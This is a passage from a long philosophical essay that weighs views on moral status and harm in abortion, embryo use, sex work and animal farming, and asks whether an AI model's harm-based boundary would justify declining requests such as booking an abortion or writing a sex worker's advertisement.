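If they are right, the counterfactual comparative account no longer supports Marquis. On that account, an event harms someone if it leaves her with a lower level of well-being than she would otherwise have had, and an aborted fetus has no level of well-being. A fetus that will be born can still be harmed, because it does have a lifetime level of well-being, as does someone in a coma who was once awake.

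Ekendahl and Johansson list several possible objections. A critic can insist that the computer does have a well-being level of zero, or that being alive and healthy is itself a form of well-being. On the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* page, where philosophers discussed the paper, one commenter made the second objection, saying that a healthy fetus is plainly doing better than a sick one. Stephen Kershnar replied that health is good only for what it makes possible. He imagined someone who has lived a wonderful life with a heart murmur that never affected it, and argued that if God could replay that life without the murmur, God would have no reason to do so.

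Neil Feit raised a more troubling case on the same page. A malevolent doctor is about to give a mindless fetus a lifetime of pain, and someone stops him. Stopping him seems to benefit the fetus, even if it never becomes conscious. Ekendahl and Johansson could say that the rescuer prevents a harm without benefiting anyone, since the pain would have given the fetus a lifetime level of well-being. But then an opponent of abortion can say that abortion is wrong because it prevents an enormous benefit, even though it harms no one. Ekendahl and Johansson mention that possibility but set it aside because their subject is harm, not the morality of abortion. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that "harm" is the wrong word for what happens to the fetus. A harm boundary depends on that word, so a dispute over whether a fetus that never becomes conscious has zero well-being or no level of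 well-being at all could determine whether the patient gets help.

### A status that depends on what happens next

Many pregnant women love their fetuses from the start, and few people think they are making a mistake. If such love is fitting only for a being with moral status, early fetuses seem to have that status, and abortion looks hard to defend. In *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter* (2024), Elizabeth Harman answers that a living thing has moral status if and only if it is conscious at some point in its existence. An early fetus that will be born therefore already has moral status, but one that will die before it becomes conscious never does.

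The most natural complaint about this view is that "you just can't lose". If a woman has an abortion, the fetus turns out to be one that it was fine to abort, and if she doesn't, it turns out to be one that it would have been wrong to harm. Harman replies that we should first ask whether an act would harm anything, and then whether that thing would have status if we did it. The complaint reverses this order by first listing the beings that have status and then asking whether the act would harm them. She thinks abortion does harm the fetus, but the harmed fetus would be one that never becomes conscious.

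Her reply makes the view coherent, but it does not remove the suspicion that whether a being matters should not depend on whether someone kills it. Lee, who thinks a being's status comes from its nature, would reject the view. The view is attractive mainly because it lets us respect both the grief of a woman who miscarries a wanted pregnancy and the judgement of a woman who ends an unwanted one and thinks she has done nothing wrong.

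### Injuries before birth

Suppose a pregnant woman drinks heavily and her child is born with fetal alcohol syndrome. All these positions can explain why the child has a complaint. Lee says that the woman injured a being with rights, and Marquis that she damaged a valuable future. Harman says that the fetus already mattered because it would become conscious. Ekendahl and Johansson say that the drinking lowered the child's lifetime well-being. McMahan says that the fetus had little interest in avoiding the injury, but that the injury violates rights the child will have later.

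A rule for assistants that fetuses do not count would therefore be wrong on all of these views. If a woman who plans to have her baby asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the assistant has a future child to consider, whatever it thinks about abortion.

Perry Hendricks uses the same case to argue against abortion. He argues that if it is immoral to impair an organism to some degree, then, other things being equal, it is immoral to impair it more, and death is a greater impairment than fetal alcohol syndrome. Derin replies that other things are not equal, because the drinker risks injuring a future child and an abortion leaves no child to suffer. Lundgren (2021), in *Why the immorality of consuming alcohol during pregnancy cannot tell us that...*, also argues that Hendricks's argument no longer applies to abortion once we include morally essential facts that he ignores. Hendricks has a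 good counterexample to Derin's reply. If a woman eight months pregnant finishes a bottle of spirits and a car kills her five minutes later, she still seems to have acted wrongly, though no child will be born. Derin answers that she acted recklessly, given what she knew. That seems right, and it explains why she acted wrongly without assuming that death is a worse version of the same injury.

McMahan denies that a woman who has injured her fetus has a moral reason to abort it to avoid violating anyone's rights. She might seem to have such a reason if injury wrongs a future child and abortion wrongs nobody. But if a stranger had caused the injury, he argues, she would have no reason to end the pregnancy just to keep the stranger from violating someone's rights, and she has no more reason to do so when the violation would be her own. He thinks she may still have an abortion for her own sake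 if raising a disabled child would be a heavy burden on her. McMahan admits that this combination is odd, but it follows from the view that rights protect the people who hold them.

### Embryos in a clinic

IVF often produces more embryos than a patient will use, and the clinic may freeze the rest, discard them or give them to researchers. *Surplus embryo donation* notes that discarding embryos or donating them to research is unacceptable if embryos are persons. On McMahan's view, destroying an embryo only prevents someone from coming into existence. Harman's view implies that an embryo matters from the start if it becomes a child, but never matters if it is discarded.

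Marquis's position is less clear. He allows for exceptions very early in development, when there may not yet be a definite individual. What would otherwise have happened to the embryo also matters. On the counterfactual comparative account, thawing a frozen embryo that nobody was going to transfer does not harm it, because it had no future to lose. Discarding an embryo that would otherwise have become a child could deprive it of a whole life. Two identical acts in the same laboratory could then differ morally because of the patient's plans, which Lee would find absurd.

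Suppose a couple transfer an embryo with a genetic condition that will cause a disability, though they could have transferred a different one. If the child's life is worth living, the counterfactual comparative account implies that they have not harmed her, because she would otherwise never have been born. If they had instead injured a healthy embryo and caused the same disability, they would have harmed the resulting child, even if her life were just as good, because she would have had a better life without the injury.

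Some critics of selection object mainly on behalf of living disabled people, whose moral status nobody disputes, rather than the embryo. They argue that ending a wanted pregnancy because of a disability expresses the view that disabled people are worth less, and their argument extends naturally to choosing embryos. Defenders reply that women can take folic acid to prevent disabilities without insulting anyone, and that a couple may be worried only about whether they can cope. The critics have a stronger case when parents base their decision on a distorted picture of disabled people's lives.

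### The violinist

In an argument published in 1971, Thomson granted that the fetus has a right to life. In her example, you wake up in a hospital bed connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease. His admirers have kidnapped you because only your kidneys can clean his blood. If you stay for nine months he will recover, and if you unplug yourself he will die. Thomson thought it obvious that you may unplug yourself. The violinist's right to life does not give him a right to use your body. She suggested that a right to life may only be a right not to be killed unjustly.

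Many people reply that the case fits only pregnancies that result from rape, since a woman who chose to have sex is partly responsible for the fetus's need for her. In a variant that partly answers this objection, you know about the kidnappers, hire bodyguards and go about your normal life, but they catch you anyway. It still seems that you may leave, even though you could have avoided the risk by staying at home. A woman whose contraception fails is in a similar position. The variant applies less well to a woman who took no precautions, and critics who think parents owe their children special care will reject the comparison with a stranger.

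Another reply is that abortion kills, whereas unplugging the violinist only withdraws help. McMahan disagrees about abortions that merely remove the fetus, uninjured, from the woman's body. He thinks she is continuously keeping it alive, so removing it only ends her support. He contrasts this with taking your kidney back from someone who stole it and has lived with it for some time, which would count as killing him because he no longer relies on you to keep him alive. This defence is harder to apply to methods that destroy the fetus directly, though Thomson's followers can say that even killing is permissible when it is the only way to stop providing support.

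Thomson's argument for abortion doesn't justify discarding a frozen embryo, since nobody's body is keeping it alive. Someone who accepts her argument and believes that rights begin at conception could therefore allow a patient to have an abortion but still object to a clinic discarding frozen embryos.

### The patient's request

At the patient's stage of pregnancy, the positions answer the questions of status, setback and wrong as follows.

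| Position | Moral status | Made worse off | Wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational nature | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Thomson is right |
| Future like ours | Follows from what it can lose | Yes | Yes, without a very strong justification |
| Time-relative interests | Less than a person's | No present interest at stake | No |
| Consciousness threshold | No | No | No |
| No well-being level | Left open | No | Left open |
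| Ever-conscious view | No, if the abortion goes ahead | Yes | No |
| Violinist | Granted for argument's sake | Yes | No |

A single "no" in a row means that, on that view, there is no victim in the full sense, so an assistant could help without holding that the embryo is worthless. To refuse on grounds of harm, the assistant would need a "yes" in every column, which requires an answer to Thomson. Counting rows does not show which view is true, and how to act while unsure is a separate problem. The wording of the boundary also matters, because a rule that treats every setback as harm would forbid help even on Harman's and Thomson's views, although both philosophers conclude that the woman may wrong nobody.

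The assistant is a third party, which is a problem for defending abortion as self-defence. Some philosophers think that a person may kill an innocent threat to save herself, but that outsiders may not take sides between two innocent people. If they are right, a woman's right to an abortion would not imply that a doctor may perform one or that an assistant may book it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a persuasive reason to doubt this restriction. If a temporarily insane man rushes at someone, anyone may stop him, even though he is blameless. Thomson's case is also more about withdrawing support than fighting off an attacker, and it would be strange if you were allowed to disconnect yourself from the violinist but nobody was allowed to help you.

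The answers would change if the patient were 24 weeks pregnant. Her fetus might be conscious by then, and if so, the consciousness threshold, the argument from well-being levels and Harman's view would no longer rule out a victim. McMahan could still say that the fetus's interest in living is weak enough for the woman's reasons to outweigh it. Thomson's argument would still let the woman stop supporting the fetus. But the fetus might now survive outside her body, and the right to unplug the violinist does not include a right to ensure his death.

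## Whether sex work harms the adults who do it

Nobody doubts the moral status of the woman who wants an advertisement and a screening routine, so people mainly disagree about whether selling sex makes her worse off. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often clients attack sex workers, and partly about what makes a life go well. It is also hard to tell how much of any harm comes from the work and how much from the law, other people's contempt or the poverty that led her to it.

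### Two ways to measure a life

On a preference theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Most versions count only informed wants, so a man who unknowingly drinks poisoned wine doesn't benefit from getting what he wanted. On an objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, friendship and love.

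Suppose a woman gives up a cleaning job to work as an escort. She now pays her rent on time and is home when her son gets back from school. She finds most of her clients tedious, and she has stopped looking for a partner, though she says she doesn't miss having one. A preference theorist will probably say that she is better off, since she has more of what she wants and knows what the work involves. An objective-list theorist who puts great weight on love may say that she is worse off, however content she is. Another who puts more weight on security and time with her son might conclude that the change did her good. So objective-list theorists can't settle the matter without deciding how much each item counts.

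People with few options sometimes learn to want very little, and a preference theory then implies that they are doing well. An objective-list theory avoids this problem, but whoever writes the list may build in their own views about sex.

In *Is prostitution harmful?*, Moen tries not to choose between theories. He treats harm as whatever is detrimental to well-being, but excludes damage that people suffer only because they believe an act is damaging. He says that if a billion people felt disgust and guilt after eating pork, the harm would come from their religious convictions rather than the pork. This distinction is reasonable for deciding what to blame, but a woman who feels ashamed of her work is worse off for the shame, wherever it comes from.

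### Whether selling sex is harmful in itself

Moen argues that if casual sex is harmless, selling sex is harmless too. He accepts that people who sell sex have high rates of depression and insomnia, and a suicide rate six times the average. But he points out that doctors could have cited similar figures about homosexuals in the 1920s and 1930s, and most of us now blame those figures on how society treated homosexuals. He claims only that a correlation can't show that the activity itself does the damage, not that the two cases are the same.

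Settegast (2018), in *Prostitution and the Good of Sex*, accepts that casual sex is normally harmless but argues that selling sex is harmful even when it is voluntary and well regulated. The argument has four steps:

1. Activities have characteristic ends, which set the standard for doing them well. Baking, for example, aims at baked goods.
2. Sex aims at enjoyment, which for human beings is a felt experience of community with a partner and more than a pleasant sensation.
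3. Payment gives the partners incentives to mistreat each other, through failures of respect and sincerity, for example, so paid sex generally misses this end.
4. Selling sex therefore gives sex the wrong place in a person's life, which is bad for her whether or not she minds.

This argument relies on an objective good. Someone who accepts the first three steps can still resist the fourth, because an act can fail as sex but still succeed as a way of earning a living. Moen points out that eating a cheap hot dog on the run doesn't spoil anyone's ability to enjoy a romantic dinner, so a critic has to explain why paid sex would spoil unpaid sex. Some women may find that it does, but that is a claim about their experience rather than the nature of sex.

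Other critics are more concerned with what the sale expresses about women. Watson, herself a critic of the trade, surveys their arguments in *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets*. Carole Pateman argued that a client buys one-sided access to a woman's body, which gives him "the sensation of being a patriarchal master". Elizabeth Anderson argued that sex is a shared good, in which each partner recognises the other's attraction, and that payment destroys this good because each side then values the other only as a means. Anderson thinks the state should prohibit the trade, partly because it spreads damaging ideas of masculinity and femininity to people outside it.

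Pateman's description may fit many transactions, but it fits poorly when the seller is a man, as perhaps 5% to 15% of sellers are. On McLeod and colleagues' account, it also describes disrespect rather than harm. Anderson's argument is better suited to a harm boundary because it concerns harm to other people, namely women in general, but it needs evidence that the trade changes how men treat them.

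Catharine MacKinnon argues that most, if not all, prostitution rests on force. Many women enter the trade because they are poor, many began as children, and many have a history of sexual abuse. She adds that the payment is itself coercive, since the woman would not otherwise want the sex. The facts about poverty and abuse are good reasons to look hard at any particular woman's consent. But the claim about money would make most paid work coerced, since hardly anyone would clean offices without pay. A defender of MacKinnon can reply that sex is different from cleaning, since we let employers demand that a secretary work late but forbid them to demand sex from her. Scott Anderson argues that treating sex as ordinary commerce would undermine such protections. Hallie Liberto answers that a woman can sell sex while keeping the right to stop at any moment, a right that the secretary's protection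 also preserves.

### Stigma, inequality and poor options

Martha Nussbaum thinks critics have misidentified the problem. In 1998 she wrote that all of us except the unemployed and the independently wealthy "take money for the use of our body". She recalls Adam Smith's remark that people of his day regarded singing or dancing for money as a kind of public prostitution, and that opera singers earned enormous sums partly to make up for the disgrace, a stigma that has since gone. She also imagines a "colonoscopy artist", who is paid to let doctors try out instruments inside her body. We might regulate such a job if it were dangerous, but few of us would call her immoral. In a statement reproduced in Grunberg's *Skills training*, Nussbaum says that when no force or children are involved, the most urgent issue is working women's poor job opportunities and lack of control over their conditions.

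The comparison with other bodily work is persuasive about degradation but less so about safety. Watson points out that medical staff who risk contact with blood must wear protective equipment, while a sex worker has little more than a condom, which clients often ask her not to use. She also notes that a shopkeeper may not turn customers away because of their race, whereas almost everyone thinks a woman should be free to refuse sex for any reason. Even defenders of sex work therefore treat sex as special in some respects. This means ordinary employment rules would not be enough to protect sex workers, though it doesn't make selling sex harmful.

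Debra Satz agrees with Nussbaum that nothing is wrong with exchanging sex for money as such, but she thinks the trade is wrong if it represents women as men's sexual servants and so helps keep women in an inferior position. She says this is an empirical question and that we need much more evidence to answer it. She opposes banning the trade because bans further harm the women in it. Her position implies that the same advertisement could contribute to an injustice in one society and be innocent in a more equal one.

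In *Liberalism and Prostitution* (2010), Peter de Marneffe accepts that most prostitution is voluntary but argues that it commonly harms the people who do it, and that this harm justifies some paternalistic laws. According to Yankah, who reviewed the book, de Marneffe emphasises lasting psychological damage that makes close relationships harder. He holds that a law may limit a woman's liberty if her reasons to prefer living under it outweigh everyone's reasons against it, including her own. Those reasons depend on her objective interests and not just on what she wants now. He rejects a complete ban because he considers sexual freedom an important liberty, but he thinks the state may reduce the opportunities to sell sex, for example by punishing buyers or licensing brothels. He doesn't claim to know which policy works best.

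Yankah objects to de Marneffe's appeal to what a woman may later prefer, because her future self doesn't exist yet and her present choices will partly determine what that self wants. Even if de Marneffe is right about her welfare, he is defending interference for her own good, which gives an assistant no reason under the harm boundary to turn her away.

### Sex workers and survivors

Sex workers have campaigned on their own behalf since at least the 1970s, when Margo St. James founded the American group COYOTE ("Call Off Your Old Tired Ethics"). The World Charter for Prostitutes' Rights of 1985 demanded the decriminalisation of all adult prostitution and an end to health checks imposed only on prostitutes. Similar groups helped change the law in New Zealand and in parts of Australia, as *Sex worker led campaigns to decriminalise sex work in Australia* (Kim, 2022) describes. These campaigners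 don't all claim that the work is pleasant. The Canadian writer and sex worker Sarah M., quoted in *The Problem With (Sex) Work* (Frase, 2012), says that sex work is degrading because all waged work is, which "just makes it unexceptional".

Some women who have left prostitution campaign to abolish it. Watson cites writers including Rachel Moran, who began selling sex in Ireland as a teenager, for the view that prostitution is sexual exploitation or paid rape. Many abolitionists support the Nordic model, which Sweden introduced in 1999. It punishes people who buy sex but not those who sell it, and offers sellers help to leave.

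Neither group speaks for everyone. People still in the trade have reasons to defend it, and those who campaign after leaving probably had worse experiences than most. Abel, Fitzgerald and Brunton (2007) found a more mixed picture in New Zealand, where they surveyed 772 sex workers and interviewed 58 for *The Impact of the Prostitution Reform Act*. Of those surveyed, 73% had started because they needed money for household expenses, 83% valued the flexible hours and 39% said they enjoyed the sex. About half had stopped at least once and then returned, mainly for financial reasons. A preference theorist could read these answers as evidence of a sensible choice, while a critic could read them as evidence that people keep returning because they are poor.

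### Violence and ill health

Püffel, Orbay and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of sexual violence against sex workers*, combined 207 studies covering nearly 158,000 people in 98 countries. They estimated that 26.3% of sex workers have experienced sexual violence at some time (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 31.0%). The figure was 19.0% for violence at work and 20.4% for violence by an intimate partner. Workers who had experienced sexual violence had 1.85 times the odds of mental health problems, but most of the studies collected data at only one point in time and can't show which came first.

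These figures are hard to compare with those for other women. The World Health Organization estimates that 6% of women experience sexual violence from someone other than a partner, which makes sex work look very dangerous. But another meta-analysis found that one in three women experience sexual violence from anyone, which would make sex workers look safer than average. That result is hard to believe and suggests that the studies defined violence differently.

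The differences within the trade are clearer. Shah (2026), in *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, cites an English survey in which 44% of outdoor workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers. Street workers may have only a moment to judge a driver, while indoor workers often vet clients at length and get references from colleagues. Street workers are also more likely to be homeless or have serious drug problems, as *The impact of policing and homelessness on violence experienced by women* notes, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

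Pay is also much better indoors. One study that Shah cites estimated that American women selling sex online earned about $3,850 a week in 2024 dollars, compared with a median of $1,060 for all women. She and a colleague have argued that sex workers earn more because clients have to compensate them for the risks of disease, violence and arrest. If they are right, high pay partly reflects how dangerous the work is.

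### Harm from the work and harm from the law

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of law enforcement is a 2018 review by Platt, Grenfell and colleagues, *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers' health*. They pooled studies comparing sex workers who had experienced repressive policing, such as arrests, raids or extortion, with those who had not. The first group had 2.99 times the odds of violence from clients and others (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 4.57), 1.87 times the odds of HIV or another sexually transmitted infection, and 1.42 times the odds of sex without a condom. Odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the second group suffered violence, for example, an odds ratio of 2.99 would mean that about 43% of the first group did.

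Interviews suggested how policing could cause this. Workers avoiding the police moved to isolated places, lost touch with colleagues and were reluctant to carry condoms. But all the studies were observational, and police may target the street workers who were already in most danger. None of the quantitative studies measured the effect of decriminalisation, or the separate effect of a ban on buying sex. Eight years later, Püffel and colleagues still found no quantitative study from a fully decriminalised setting. They detected no difference in sexual violence between legal systems, but they were mostly comparing full with partial criminalisation. They warned against concluding that the law makes no difference.

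Sudden changes in the law provide better evidence about causes. In East Java, one district criminalised sex work almost overnight while neighbouring areas did not. Researchers tested sex workers before and after the change, and infection rates rose by 27.3 percentage points, or 58%, relative to the other areas. Condoms also became more expensive and harder to get. In Rhode Island, a court decision unexpectedly made indoor prostitution legal between 2003 and 2009. Shah, who co-wrote both studies, reports that gonorrhoea among women fell by 40% and reported rapes by 31% to 34%. These figures cover the whole state, so they don't measure how much safer sex workers became. Still, the two studies make it hard to argue that the work alone causes the infections.

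New Zealand decriminalised sex work in 2003. Abel and colleagues could compare conditions before and after the change only in Christchurch, where they had carried out a similar survey in 1999. By 2006, brothel and escort workers there were more likely to have refused a client in the past year and less likely to feel pressured to accept one. About as many as before told their doctor about their work, which suggests that stigma persists after the laws that reinforce it are repealed. The researchers had no comparison city, so they can't rule out other causes of the improvement. Abel (2014) also cautions in *A decade of Decrim sex work down under but not underground* that other countries may not have the same experience, since New Zealand is small and has tighter borders than EU countries.

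Both sides cite the government's review of the New Zealand law. *New Zealand’s Approaches to Regulating the Commodification of the Female Body* (Otterman, 2023) explains that supporters point to the finding that about 65% of workers interviewed felt more able to refuse clients than before. Critics such as Moran note that most workers thought the law could do little about violence. The review also found that 3% reported rape by a client. With between 3,500 and 6,000 sex workers in the country, that would be roughly 100 to 180 people. Supporters are comparing the present with the past, while critics are comparing it with a world in which nobody is raped at work. The supporters' comparison is more useful for choosing between laws, because no available law would end rape at work.

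The evidence on punishing buyers is less encouraging than advocates of the policy hoped. In Northern Ireland, transactions and prices both fell at first, but three years later there was little sign of reduced demand. After Britain penalised men for soliciting in public, one study found that the remaining clients were riskier, perhaps because cautious men are the easiest to deter. *Criminalisation of clients* reports that many street workers in Vancouver stayed reluctant to seek police protection because they feared that officers would use what they learned to catch clients. Advocates of the Nordic model can reply that it is also meant to change what men think they are entitled to buy, which may take a generation. That could be true, but in the meantime some of the women it is meant to protect may be in more danger.

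Whether the harm comes from the work or the law matters a great deal to a legislator, since only one of them may need to change. It matters less to the woman with the advertisement, because she has to decide whether to sell sex under existing laws and prejudices. An assistant has to decide whether to help her under the same conditions.

### People the studies miss

Researchers cannot draw a random sample of sex workers because no register of them exists, so they recruit through clinics, support groups and the street. Püffel and colleagues warn against generalising their figures to all sex workers, because the studies overrepresent street workers and include few escorts. In the studies that covered street settings, 38% of participants had worked outdoors, whereas estimates for the American trade as a whole range from 10% to 30%. The overall figure of 26.3% may therefore be a poor guide to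 the risks facing a woman who advertises online and works indoors.

Other samples are probably biased in the opposite direction. Abel and colleagues worked with the New Zealand Prostitutes' Collective, which had campaigned for the new law, and excluded people who spoke too little English to answer the questions, which left out many migrants. The law still bars migrants without permanent residence from sex work. Three researchers quoted by Otterman point out that surveys also miss women who have died.

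Counts of trafficking vary even more, because they depend on how trafficking is defined. A narrow definition requires force, fraud or coercion. MacKinnon argues that under international law any prostitution from which a third party profits is trafficking, including work in a brothel. In the New Zealand review, 3.9% of sex workers said that someone had made them do it. But Abel and colleagues estimate that more than half of the workers in the areas they studied were in brothels or escort agencies, and MacKinnon's definition would count them all as victims of trafficking. American law also counts everyone under 18 in the trade, forced or not. Shah reports that some studies link legalisation to more trafficking and others to less, and that critics fault much of this work for unreliable data. Anyone who cites a trafficking figure as evidence that a typical escort is a victim should say which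 definition it uses.

### The advertisement and the screening routine

The screening routine is the easier request. It might include asking another worker for a reference, checking a phone number against a list of violent clients and telling a friend when to expect a call. *Risk and resilience in the red lights*, a 2026 review, lists screening among the precautions that criminalisation makes harder. Someone who thinks selling sex is bad for the worker has as much reason as anyone to want her to avoid a violent man. Screening might keep her in the trade for longer by making the work safer, but few critics of the trade would accept leaving her in danger to encourage her to quit.

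The advertisement is a harder case because it brings her more of the work that critics think harms her. If Settegast is right, each new client adds to a real loss in her life, while on a preference theory the advertisement helps her get what she wants. Given Feinberg's maxim about consent, an assistant doesn't have to decide between these views as long as her consent is sound. An assistant that refused on grounds of harm would have to agree with MacKinnon about consent or with Anderson about the effects on other women. MacKinnon's general argument is too sweeping to show that this woman's consent is defective, and Satz is right that we lack the evidence to establish the effects on others.

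There is also some evidence that advertising makes the work safer. Online advertisements help women work indoors and independently, and give them time to vet clients before meeting them. After the American site Backpage closed in 2018, researchers surveyed 98 sex workers. Of these, 73% said they had become less financially secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and came from social media and activist networks, so the figures may be too high. It is still plausible that the closure made sex workers less safe and less financially secure, because a woman who loses her advertisements may turn to the street or to a manager who takes a share of her earnings.

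The answer could be different if someone else asked for the advertisement. If a manager wants to advertise four women, the consent that matters is theirs, and he profits from their work. An assistant would need some reason to think the women had agreed, whereas a woman writing about herself has already given some evidence of what she wants.

### Whether calling her a victim wrongs her

Kamala Kempadoo argues that feminists who describe prostitution as violence against women discount the agency of those who do it. Many are migrants who left home because they were poor, which she regards as a rational decision under difficult circumstances. According to Otterman, people are more accepting of sex work when it pays well and the worker enjoys it, so a woman who complains about her conditions risks losing what acceptance she has. If people treat every complaint as proof that she is a victim, she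 has a reason to keep quiet about a bad client or an unfair manager.

Disagreeing with a sex worker who says she is doing well doesn't necessarily wrong her. People are sometimes mistaken about their own lives, and a friend who tells her that she would be happier in another job treats her as someone who can weigh reasons. Someone could offer her Settegast's argument in the same spirit. She has a much stronger complaint against someone who treats her consent as worthless and her account of her life as a symptom, because then nothing she says could count as evidence that she is doing well.

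Dismissing survivors wrongs them in a similar way. Linda Marchiano, who starred in the pornographic film *Deep Throat*, said that her abusive husband had coerced her into it, and testified that anyone who watches it is watching her rape. Her case shows that apparent willingness can be misleading. If a user mentions that someone else sets her prices and keeps her passport, an assistant has evidence that she is being coerced and should respond to it, such as by telling her where to get help. Selling sex is, by itself, much weaker evidence of coercion, and it isn't enough to overrule what she says about herself.

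## Whether using animals wrongs them

Hardly anyone doubts that chickens can suffer, so the dispute over raising them in sheds is mostly about whether farmers owe them anything and, if so, how much their suffering counts against the benefit of cheap meat. With fish, crabs and insects, people also disagree about whether the animals feel anything.

### Equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* (1986) extends the central demand of the campaigns for racial and sexual equality to animals. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. A racist gives extra weight to the interests of his own race, and a speciesist does the same for his own species. Under Singer's principle, a chicken's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a person's interest in avoiding a similar pain. The principle doesn't require anyone to treat chickens like people,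 because their interests differ; a chicken has no interest in learning to read, for example. Researchers now test language models for speciesist bias.

Peter Carruthers, who rejects Singer's conclusion, points out in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering* that Singer's argument does not rest on utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the best total balance of satisfaction over frustration. Singer wants people with other moral theories to accept the argument too. But he is a utilitarian and judges particular practices by adding up everyone's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* applies this method to factory farming, which kills an estimated 8 billion animals a year in the United States. A utilitarian can defend factory farming only if ending it would frustrate more interests than it satisfies. Diners would pay more and farmers would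 lose income, but it is hard to believe that these losses exceed what the animals go through.

Singer's best-known argument compares animals with humans who have similar capacities. Suppose someone says that we may farm chickens because they lack reason, language or a moral sense. As *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* explains, young children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack these things too. If that lack makes it permissible to farm chickens, it should also make it permissible to farm these humans. Nobody accepts that, so having these capacities can't be what makes it wrong to farm us.

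One reply is that the capacity to suffer sets a minimum level of moral consideration. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* suggests that writers on human equality focus on suffering because it is a lowest common denominator, shared by all human beings whatever else they lack. A critic can agree that everyone who suffers deserves some consideration but think that other things add to it. Another defender of animals raises a deeper objection, to the adding up itself.

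### Animals as bearers of rights

Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, objects that utilitarians value feelings and not the individuals who have them. He compares an individual to a cup. A utilitarian cares whether the liquid in it is sweet or bitter, but places no value on the cup. Regan imagines killing his rich, cranky Aunt Bea, who wants to go on living, and giving a large part of her money to a children's hospital. If enough children benefit and nobody finds out, the benefits outweigh the harm, but Regan holds that the killing is still plainly wrong.

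Regan argues instead that individuals have inherent value, which does not depend on their usefulness to anyone and is equal in all who have it. A being has this value if it is a "subject of a life", which means that it wants, remembers and expects things, and that its life can go better or worse for it. Chickens probably qualify, since they can recognise many other birds and navigate a social hierarchy.

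Regan therefore calls for an end to commercial animal farming and to all use of animals in science. A farmer who gives a veal calf straw, space and companions reduces its suffering but still treats it as a resource, which Regan thinks is the basic wrong.

The main objection to Regan is that he makes no allowance for need. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, his position condemns hunting even by people in the Arctic who could not live on plants. Regan's followers could reply that need excuses these hunters without making the killing right. His claim about equality is also harder to accept than his verdict on Aunt Bea, because someone can agree that a chicken is more than a resource without agreeing that it has as much value as she does.

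### Duties about animals but not to them

Immanuel Kant thought that only rational beings are ends in themselves. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* notes that he knew animals were sentient, so he wasn't denying their pain. He held that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work violates no duty to the dog, but damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Our duties concerning animals are therefore indirect, since we owe them to people. According to Timmermann, Kant's practical advice about animals was sensible and even progressive, but Kant thought we should treat animals decently solely for humanity's sake.

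This makes the dog's protection depend on a psychological claim, and *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) objects that the claim may be false. If a slaughterman is gentle with his family, Kant has little basis for objecting to how he treats animals. In *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, Sebo (2005) argues that if only rationality is an end in itself, as Kant holds, then people too have merely indirect status in much of what they do, since they also eat, rest and avoid pain as animals do. Christine Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, accepts direct duties to animals for a similar reason. She argues that when we ask other people to respect our desire to avoid pain, we are asking them to value something that comes from our animal nature.

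Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, reaches Kant's conclusion by a different argument. He assumes that most animals have conscious experiences much like ours. But he thinks moral rules are the ones rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with each other. A rational agent, in his sense, can follow universal rules and think about what would happen if everyone adopted them, which animals can't do. The agents making the agreement have no reason to protect animals, and some would veto any rule that did because of the burdens it would impose.

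Babies aren't rational agents either, so Carruthers needs a separate argument for giving them moral standing. The agents want rules that will keep the peace. People love their babies and aged parents as deeply as they love anything, and would fight a state that used them in experiments. Agents who foresee this will give every human being moral standing. Carruthers thinks love of pets does not have the same effect, because it is usually weaker and may not exist in every culture.

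This answers the argument from humans with similar capacities, but it makes a baby's standing depend on how adults feel about babies. Carruthers replies that babies still end up with the same basic protections as everyone else. They do, but most of us think experimenting on a baby would be wrong because of what it would do to the baby, even if it caused no unrest. Allen Wood gives babies a more direct claim by extending moral status to beings that potentially have a rational nature. His suggestion resembles Lee's argument about embryos, and anyone who uses it to exclude chickens will find it hard to exclude embryos too.

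Carruthers also has to explain what is wrong with torturing a cat. He imagines Astrid, who leaves the solar system in a rocket without a radio and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard, which nobody else will ever know. Carruthers says she acts wrongly because she displays cruelty, which is a vice because cruel people are likely to mistreat other people. He accepts that cruelty to animals and cruelty to humans may go together only in some cultures. In a culture where they don't, he says, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of its meat would not be displaying cruelty. This is the least believable part of his view, because the dog suffers just as much in that culture as in any other.

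People can object to a practice because of what it does to character without thinking that it has a victim. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse came to see her own taste for meat as greedy and self-indulgent, though she did not come to think that animals have rights. Her objection, like those of many adults Haidt interviewed, would not count as moral if morality were limited to harm.

### Status that comes in degrees

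The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls theories "direct but unequal" if they hold that animals matter for their own sakes, but less than human beings do. On these theories, even the same pain counts for less when a chicken feels it than when a person does. Singer rejects this, though he can say that a person usually loses more than a chicken does by dying, because she has more plans and relationships to lose.

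A chicken's lower moral status is not enough by itself to defend the farmer. Suppose a chicken's suffering counts one-hundredth as much as similar suffering in a person. The suffering of the farmer's 20,000 birds then counts as much as that of 200 people in the same condition. The one-hundredth figure is invented, but the example shows that he needs either a much smaller figure or a reason not to add the birds' suffering together. He also has to say what his customers gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ranking of interests as crucial, important, replaceable or trivial. A diner with other food available has only a replaceable interest in eating chicken, while the bird's interest in not suffering is at least important.

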